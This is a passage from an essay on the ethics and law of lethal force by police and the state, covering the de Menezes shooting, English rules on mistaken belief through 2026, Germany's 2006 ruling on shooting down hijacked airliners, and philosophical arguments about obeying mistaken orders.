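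In any case, Gardner points out, the officers were not protecting anyone at Stockwell. They can say only that they were *trying* to do what they believed was their duty. That is an excuse, and it does not make the breach less serious. The seriousness of the breach helps determine how good the excuse has to be, including how carefully the officers should have checked the facts. Gardner accepts that officers with a good enough excuse are blameless, but adds that "exculpation" is "not the same as absolution".

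Gardner thinks that if de Menezes really had been a bomber, an officer's duty to protect him from being killed would have lapsed to the extent urgently necessary to save the other passengers. People who are morally implicated in a threat may lose some of their protection, but bystanders and hostages usually keep theirs, even when killing them is justified.

Gardner does not discuss the falling woman, but she is not implicated in her fall in any obvious moral sense. Like Sophie, a police officer at the top of the well would then owe protection to both people, while a private bodyguard would have a special duty only to the client. The officer would therefore need a stronger justification than the bodyguard for the same shot. If public authority were what permits such killings, we would expect the bodyguard to need the stronger justification.

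Suppose that it is permissible to shoot the woman, and that an officer and an armed passer-by are both at the top of the well. If it is worse for the officer to kill her, perhaps the officer should ask the passer-by to do it. That would be odd, because one reason to have a police force is that strangers shouldn't have to do such things. Gardner could answer that an officer who arranges for somebody else to kill the woman betrays her as well. That seems right, but it means that the officer cannot reduce the wrong by getting the passer-by to shoot, and it leaves the passer-by free to shoot on weaker grounds than the officer if the officer says nothing.

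Gardner also thinks that police must not divide people into those they protect and those they protect others from. Policing, unlike war, has no enemy. In the weeks after the July bombings, some officers may have come to see terrorist suspects as targets with less claim to protection. Gardner says this would be a breach of duty even if no officer broke the law, but does not say that it happened at Stockwell.

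### How sure does an officer have to be?

Whether an excuse or a subjective justification is good enough depends on how likely the threat was. In "Defensive Killing by Police", Jennifer Page analyses shootings in which an unarmed person's hand movement looked like a reach for a gun. American experts on police use of force often defend these shootings, because an officer who waits to see a gun may wait too long. Page shows that the same movement can mean very different things depending on the context, and that the risk an officer should accept varies too.

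Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that people who are about to shoot are ten times as likely as other people to reach suddenly for their waistband. An officer answering a report of gunfire finds a man who, on the evidence so far, has a 50 per cent chance of being about to shoot. When the man suddenly reaches for his waistband, the probability rises to 91 per cent. Another officer has stopped a driver for a broken tail light, and only one such driver in a thousand is about to shoot. If this driver makes the same movement, the probability rises to only about 1 per cent.

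If officers fired every time they saw this movement during a traffic stop, they would kill about a hundred harmless people for each attacker. If they always waited, they would face a 1 per cent chance of attack each time. That is a serious risk to run repeatedly, but unlike the driver, they have agreed to a dangerous job, and they chose to stop the car. By contrast, an officer who waits at the scene of the gunfire will very probably be attacked, and other people may be in danger too.

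The circumstances at Stockwell suggested danger, because would-be bombers were on the run and de Menezes had come out of a suspect's building. Passengers would have borne most of the risk of waiting and, unlike the officers, had not agreed to take it. Holding a suspect's arms also protects people less if he might have a switch in his hand than if he has a knife.

Even so, the police needed more than a suspicion. The bombs of 7 July killed an average of 13 people each. Suppose, as before, that killing one innocent person is justified only if it saves at least five, and that killing a real bomber wrongs nobody. Shooting a suspect is then justified only if the evidence makes it at least 28 per cent likely that he is about to set off a bomb. At that level, shooting him saves an expected 3.6 lives, about five times the expected 0.72 innocent deaths it causes.

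The possibility that the man was Osman was not enough to justify shooting him. If he was 50 per cent likely to be Osman, and Osman was 40 per cent likely to be carrying a working bomb the morning after his last one had failed, the probability of a bomb was 20 per cent. At that probability, the police should have kept looking for a safer way to stop him, as they had planned to do outside his home.

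The two men who fired may have had stronger evidence than this, because they believed that their colleagues had identified him. The police force had weaker evidence, since the surveillance team knew it had not identified him. So the shooting might have been permissible given the officers' evidence but impermissible given the force's. This fits the legal outcome fairly well, since a jury convicted the force and nobody charged the officers. But it also means that someone in de Menezes's position could be killed without any individual having acted unreasonably.

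### English law on mistaken belief in late 2026

The criminal law of England and Wales does not require a mistake like this to be reasonable. Under a 2008 statute that confirmed earlier cases, a jury must judge defendants on the facts as they honestly believed them to be, though it may doubt that a defendant honestly held a very unreasonable belief. The force must also have been reasonable in the situation the defendant imagined. The same rule applies to police officers, bodyguards and strangers. Scottish law does require reasonable grounds for the belief.

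De Menezes's cousin challenged this rule, among other things, at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (Scottish Legal News, *UK's failure to prosecute over fatal De Menezes shooting*). The court's earlier cases had required an honest belief held "for good reasons". In 2016 the court explained that it judges those reasons subjectively, from the position of the person who used force. It therefore could not say that the English definition of self-defence "falls short of the standard required" (quoted by the legal blogger ObiterJ, 2016).

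Civil courts, which award damages, apply a stricter test. A defendant who acted on a mistaken belief must show that it was reasonable as well as honest. For years it was unclear which test applied when a police force disciplined one of its own officers.

The question reached the courts because of an officer known as W80, who shot Jermaine Baker in 2015 while police were stopping an attempt to free a prisoner. W80 said he had thought Baker was reaching for a gun, but Baker was unarmed. Three courts answered the question differently, as Torrible explains in *R (on the application of W80) v Director General*. The first court chose the criminal test, and the Court of Appeal relied on the wording of the police regulations instead of either test. In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously chose the civil test, so an officer who made an honest but unreasonable mistake could face dismissal.

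That remained the law for three years. In October 2024 a jury acquitted the firearms officer Martyn Blake of murdering Chris Kaba, an unarmed man whose car the police had boxed in. The government then commissioned a review. The review recommended the criminal test, and the government changed the regulations with effect from 30 June 2026. The new standard, quoted in Weightmans' *Police misconduct and use of force*, is that officers "only use force when they honestly believe this to be necessary". The force should also be necessary, proportionate and reasonable.

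The phrase "criminal test" overstates the change in one respect. A misconduct panel still decides what happened on the balance of probabilities, rather than beyond reasonable doubt, according to the police watchdog IOPC's *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026). But it now judges the force in the circumstances as the officer honestly believed them to be, whereas previously the belief also had to be reasonable.

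| Proceedings in England and Wales | Does a mistaken belief have to be reasonable? |
|---|---|
| Criminal trial | No, only honest |
| Civil claim for damages | Yes |
| Police misconduct, if the allegation came to light on or after 30 June 2026 | No, only honest |
| Police misconduct, if the allegation came to light earlier | Yes, but the watchdog advises against disciplinary action if the officer would pass the new test |

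The rule in the last row decided Blake's case. The IOPC had planned to argue at a hearing that he should lose his job, relying only on the civil test. In July it decided that it was unfair to dismiss officers for something that would no longer count as misconduct, and that such cases should be dropped unless there were exceptional reasons to continue. It ended the proceedings against Blake in August, according to the Workers Revolutionary Party's *No Action Against The Police Over The Chris Kaba Killing* (2026).

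The Home Office said the new rule would give officers more confidence to act quickly and stop them being penalised for genuine mistakes. These are reasons to protect officers from punishment, but a person killed through an unreasonable mistake may still have been wronged. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness O'Loan proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to keep the civil test. She considered it critical that a mistake should be objectively reasonable.

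Thorburn and Gardner disagree about nearly everything else here, but neither would accept honest belief alone as enough. On Thorburn's account, an official who bases a decision on unreasonable beliefs has not used the power validly. Gardner thought the English rule was indefensible for anybody, and especially for police officers, who need to be unusually good at avoiding prejudice and hasty conclusions. The argument for requiring reasonable belief seems even stronger for misconduct hearings than for criminal trials. It may be wrong to imprison someone for an honest mistake, but a misconduct hearing is partly about whether a person should keep carrying a gun for the state, and a tendency to make unreasonable mistakes is clearly relevant to that.

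The rules may change again, because the Home Office began reviewing the whole system for holding police to account on 30 July 2026, according to *August 2026* (StopWatch UK, 2026).

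## The German ruling on hijacked aircraft, 2006: whether a law or an order can license the killing

No law entitled the officers at Stockwell to kill an innocent man, and probably nobody had ordered them to. Six months earlier, however, Germany had adopted a law that let its defence minister order the air force to shoot down an airliner if a hijacker was about to fly it into a building, even though this would kill passengers whom everyone knew to be innocent.

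Parliament was reacting to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in Frankfurt in January 2003. An armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over the banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He got his phone call, landed and did not resist arrest. He may well have been a nonresponsible threat.

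Under the Aviation Security Act, shooting down a plane was a last resort. The air force first had to observe the plane and try to warn and redirect it. It could then force the plane off course, make it land, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister or a deputy to order the plane's destruction only if someone clearly meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them.

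Six people challenged the law, arguing that they flew often and might one day be on such a plane. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared section 14(3) void for two reasons. First, the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons when they helped with disasters at home, so parliament had no power to pass the provision. Second, no law may authorise the state to kill the innocent people on board, whether the armed forces or the police do the shooting.

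### The dignity argument

The German constitution allows parliament to limit the right to life by statute, but makes human dignity inviolable. The court's argument about the passengers and crew runs roughly as follows:

1. A statute may limit the right to life, but not in a way that violates human dignity.
2. The state violates people's dignity if it treats them as mere objects and disregards the value that every human being has.
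3. The people on a hijacked plane are helpless and cannot influence what happens to them. If the state shoots them down to save others, it treats them as objects in its rescue operation.
4. So no statute may authorise the state to shoot them down.

The judges said that the passengers would die "as a means to save others". This isn't true in the usual philosophical sense, because the fighter pilot does not need the passengers in the way that Thomson's starving prisoner needs the baby. Shooting down the plane would work just as well if it were empty. Quong's rule against using people would therefore not protect the passengers. The judges seem to have meant something broader, that the state treats people as objects if it decides on its own that they must die when they have done nothing wrong and cannot prevent it. But an engineer who turns a trolley onto a workman to save five people does much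 the same to him, and many philosophers think the engineer may do that.

The people in the target building are as helpless as the passengers and have the same dignity. The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect them, but only by constitutional means. In effect, it gave the state's duty not to kill priority over its duty to protect, however many people on the ground were in danger. It left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack aimed to destroy the state and its legal order.

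The judges were also worried about mistakes. A pilots' association told them that interceptors can get only limited views of a suspicious plane because they cannot fly too close to it, and that a hijacker's aims can usually only be guessed until the end. A cabin crew organisation said that messages passed from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground are unreliable, and that the situation on board can change in seconds. A minister would therefore usually have to decide whether to have a plane shot down based on suspicion.

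### Threats or bystanders?

Some people argued that passengers on a hijacked plane have become part of the weapon. The court called this a "blatant denial" of their humanity. The argument also fails in the terms philosophers use for the falling woman. She is going to kill the man, who would be safe if she were not in the well, but the plane would hit the building even without its passengers. The passengers are not going to kill anyone, so even Thomson has no reason to think they have lost their right not to be killed. They are bystanders, like the innocent people tied to the raiders' horses in Lazar's village.

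Someone else on board might be a nonresponsible threat, though. Suppose the hijackers have drugged the captain, who no longer understands anything and is steering towards a stadium. If Thomson is right, the air force could shoot down a plane carrying only the captain to save one person on the ground, but it would need a lesser-evil justification if there were also a single passenger on board. If Otsuka and McMahan are right, the captain and the passenger have the same right not to be killed, so the air force would need that justification even if the captain were alone.

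When a full stadium is at risk, it hardly matters whether the passengers are threats or bystanders. Killing them looks like the lesser evil either way, because thousands of lives are at stake against a few hundred. The court's ruling is therefore stricter than any of these philosophers' views about liability. McMahan's account protects the woman in the well because killing her would save only one life, whereas the court's argument would protect her from being shot by a state official even if a thousand people were trapped at the bottom.

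### If the passengers will die anyway

As in the case of the conjoined twins in Manchester, some argued that the people killed would soon have died anyway. If the plane is going to crash into a building, shooting it down shortens the passengers' lives by only a few minutes. The English judges gave great weight to Mary's short life expectancy, but the German judges said that a person's life and dignity have the same protection however long the person has left. The hijacker in Frankfurt had landed safely, and the German judges also doubted that anyone could know that the passengers were doomed, since they might still be rescued.

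Some invented numbers help to separate these two points. Suppose 164 innocent people are on board, and killing innocent people is justified only if it saves at least five times as many. Either the hijacker will kill everyone at the target, or he is bluffing and everyone will live if the air force holds fire. The table gives the lowest probability of a real attack at which shooting is justified:

| People who would die on the ground | If doomed passengers count fully | If doomed passengers do not count |
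|---|---|---|
| 200 | Never justified | 80% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 45% |
| 20,000 | 4% | 4% |

So whether doomed passengers count matters a great deal when the numbers are fairly close, and hardly at all when a full stadium is at risk. Uncertainty matters in every row, because if the hijacker were bluffing, passengers killed by the state would lose all the years they had left. But the court denied that the state may weigh the passengers' lives in this way at all, however likely the hijacker was to crash the plane.

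### A plane with only the attacker on board

The court held, however, that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity. They have chosen to attack, and holding them responsible for their "self-determined conduct" treats them as persons rather than objects. They can also save themselves at any time by turning away or landing. This reasoning is close to McMahan's account of liability.

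The ruling does not make clear whether the state may shoot down a man who is alone in a plane and in a psychotic episode. The government had named "mentally unstable individuals" among the people who might cause such an emergency. If the exception for attackers depends on self-determined conduct, it does not cover him, and he has the same protection as the passengers. The state would then have to let him fly into a crowd. But the judges also said that the state may defend people against an "unlawful attack", and an attack can be unlawful even if the attacker is not to blame for it, so on that reading the state may shoot. The judges did not have to choose between these readings, because the provision was void for lack of legislative power. Their emphasis on responsibility fits the first reading better, but it is hard to believe that they meant to accept its consequences.

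The judges did not extend this objection to unmanned aircraft, which carry nobody whose dignity could be at stake. Recent German legislation on drones therefore leaves the ruling about passengers intact. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), added a section 15a to the Act, which lets the armed forces use weapons or jammers to prevent a catastrophe, but only against unmanned aircraft. The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026), and the Bundesrat cleared it in March. In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the Left party objected on constitutional grounds to using soldiers for police work, not to killing passengers.

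### The pilot in the dock

The Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament may not make it lawful in advance to kill the passengers of a hijacked airliner, but it expressly left open how the criminal law should treat a pilot who shot one down anyway. A criminal court might still find that the pilot had an excuse. Someone could also consistently think that the pilot would be morally justified and that no law should say so, because a law would give the same power to every future minister, including careless ones.

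Ferdinand von Schirach, a German lawyer and writer, put such a pilot on trial in his play *Terror*, which opened in 2015. A hijacked plane with 164 passengers is heading for a packed football stadium, and a fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots it down. The audience votes on whether he is guilty of murder. By the time of the London run in 2017, 330,861 people around the world had voted, according to *Guilty. Not Guilty. What’s already been decided…*, a post by the Lyric, the theatre that staged that run. Of these, 61 per cent (201,705) voted to acquit and 39 per cent (129,156) to convict. Von Schirach told The Theatre Times that he was surprised so many people agreed with the prosecutor.

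A random sample of this size would be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but these voters had chosen to see a play about this question, and a larger audience does not correct for that. Von Schirach said in the Goethe-Institut's *Interview with the author Ferdinand von Schirach* that the result changes from night to night because different people come. The voters had also just heard the arguments as one author wrote them. Those who voted to acquit might have thought that the pilot was right, that he was wrong but had an excuse, or only that he did not deserve a murderer's sentence. The votes are not evidence about obedience, since this pilot had orders not to shoot.

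### Obeying a mistaken order

Suppose instead that a minister had ordered the pilot to shoot. Contracts and oaths do not seem to make a forbidden killing permissible, but an order from a legitimate state might, because such an order is supposed to settle who gets to decide.

Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, compares a soldier to a jailer. A court has convicted a prisoner after a fair trial that considered all the evidence, but the jailer has good reason to think the verdict was wrong. Many people believe the jailer still should not let the prisoner out. The mistake is the court's, and a jailer who opened the cell would be taking over the jobs of judge and jury. If that is right, a soldier might likewise be permitted to carry out a mistaken order, and the wrong would be the commander's.

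The argument covers only some orders. The authority must be legitimate, act in good faith and have considered everything the soldier knows. It must have good reason to believe that the people to be killed pose a wrongful and deadly threat that only killing them can stop. The killing must also be one that would be permissible if the authority's beliefs were true. Estlund also accepts that authority can lapse if obeying would be disastrous enough or if the mistake is obvious.

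The natural objection is that killing is too serious for an order to justify, and that only preventing death or injury, or the target's responsibility for a wrongful threat, could justify it. Estlund answers with an imaginary war. Crushia invades Nukraine with a million soldiers, most of whom had no real choice about fighting. During the war they kill or seriously injure 450,000 people, so the average soldier harms fewer than one person and is an immediate danger to others for only a tiny part of the time. There would be little bloodshed if Nukraine did not resist. If only death, injury and responsibility count, most of Nukraine's killings are wrong and it has to surrender, which many people will find implausible. Yet it also seems doubtful that a private citizen of Nukraine may kill the same conscripts without orders. If that would be wrong, it is the order that permits Nukraine's soldiers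 to kill them.

This is a good objection to the claim that orders could never matter, but it supports less than it seems to. In the example, Nukraine's independence is really at stake, which might justify killing conscripts who are not responsible. The order settles only who may act on that justification. When the order is a mistake, there may be no justification to act on. Estlund admits that the case does not prove the view, and says only that neither side can treat the other's position as absurd.

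Others reply that the obedient soldier is merely excused. Estlund asks what the excuse could be, since being given an order does not in itself involve fear or deception. A soldier who knows that the order is wrong cannot plead ignorance. Estlund says that appealing to the apparent safety of refusing when lives are at stake changes the subject, because it advises people who do not know whether they may obey without settling whether they may.

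Suppose a commander orders a police officer at the top of the well to shoot the falling woman. If the commander thinks she is an assassin who jumped, but the officer saw the wind blow her in, the conditions are not met because the officer knows more than the commander. If the commander knows she is innocent, the argument does not apply because there is no factual mistake, and the shot is permissible only if it would have been permissible without the order. The argument is more useful when the officer and the commander have the same evidence but interpret it differently. For example, the officer may think a man with a knife is probably psychotic, while the commander thinks he probably isn't. Even then, the comparison with the jailer is imperfect, because the prisoner has had a hearing and the man with the knife has not.

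### When an officer should refuse

Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, gives officers more room to refuse. He argues that we all have a duty not to expose our neighbours to the dangers of life without a state, and that we can fulfil it only by treating a legitimate state's orders as binding. If orders bound us only when they were correct, they would be advice. So a reasonably just state that acts in good faith can create a duty to obey even when it is mistaken, though other duties may outweigh this duty.

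In his hospital example, a doctor has no authority to make a nurse sing or to make the nurse kill a patient. But the doctor can oblige the nurse to give a patient a pill that the doctor reasonably believes will help, even if it will in fact be lethal. A nurse who has good reason to think the pill is lethal, and is confident enough about this, should refuse. People must also check an order more carefully when a mistake is more likely and would be more unjust.

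An order for police to kill someone whom everybody knows to be harmless is like the order to kill the patient, and does not bind anyone. An order to shoot a man whom the commander wrongly takes for a bomber is like the case of the pill. An officer who has checked as well as possible and has no good reason to doubt the order should obey it, but one who can see that the man is unarmed should not. Since 2006, a German pilot could hardly rely on this argument to shoot down an airliner, because the court ruled that the state has no power to give such orders.

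McMahan calls the idea behind such views "moral alchemy". He asks how a political relationship among some people could give them a right to kill others who are not part of it. Renzo replies that outsiders benefit too. Swedes are better off if Danes go to war only when a legitimate Danish state decides in good faith that they should. Similarly, someone in a psychotic episode is better off if armed officers follow orders than if each acts on impulse. But most of that benefit comes from officers holding fire when told to, which does not require a matching duty to shoot when told to.

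Renzo and Estlund also disagree about whether an obedient soldier wrongs the person they kill. Renzo says the soldier can be permitted to kill someone and still wrong them. Estlund finds this paradoxical, and thinks that if the soldier may obey, only the people who gave the order have done wrong.

### Authority justified by its results

Another argument for obedience is that people sometimes act better by following orders than by following their own judgement. In *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, Parry and Viehoff examine a version that the legal scholar Adil Haque uses to defend the laws of war. They accept the basic idea but argue that the usual test is too easy to pass.

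Parry and Viehoff imagine Dean, an ambulance driver who gets overexcited at high speed and endangers pedestrians. He drives more safely if he obeys a radio controller who sends him down quieter streets. He would drive more safely still if he listened to soothing music, but then he could not hear the controller. The usual test compares obeying only with relying on his own judgement, so it implies that he must obey. They think this is clearly wrong and that he should listen to the music. An order is binding on these grounds only if no other method open to the person would work better.

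For example, suppose that a group of police officers would wrongly shoot ten people if they relied on their own judgement, six if they always followed their commander, and three if they followed a simple rule of backing away from anyone with a knife whenever they safely could. Although following the commander is better than relying on their own judgement, an order to stand their ground and shoot does not bind the officers if they are capable of following the rule.

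Even an order that passes the stricter test may give little protection to the person who obeys it. In another of their examples, a private and a general both wrongly believe that their side's war is just. The private will kill fewer innocent people if he obeys the general than if he chooses his own targets, so he has good reason to follow the general's orders. But the people he kills still have a right not to be killed. He can still be blamed, may owe compensation and can be liable to defensive harm.

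Parry and Viehoff call authority of this kind "remedial", because it makes up for a person's failure to meet a duty without cancelling that duty. They contrast it with authority that changes what the person's duties are. A man on a beach has no duty to save two people if he would have to swim through dangerous currents, but he acquires one when an expert on the currents directs him along a safe sandbank. A commander can also change what an officer ought to do by reporting that a second team has a net ready under the falling woman. The officer's duty changes because there is now a harmless way to save the man, and it would change in the same way if a passer-by had pointed out the net.

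An order to kill someone who is not responsible usually offers no such option. If the order is only remedial, the officer may be right to trust the commander in general and still do wrong to the person he shoots. The friend sitting opposite de Menezes could then justifiably have knocked the gun aside, even if a commander had ordered the shot.
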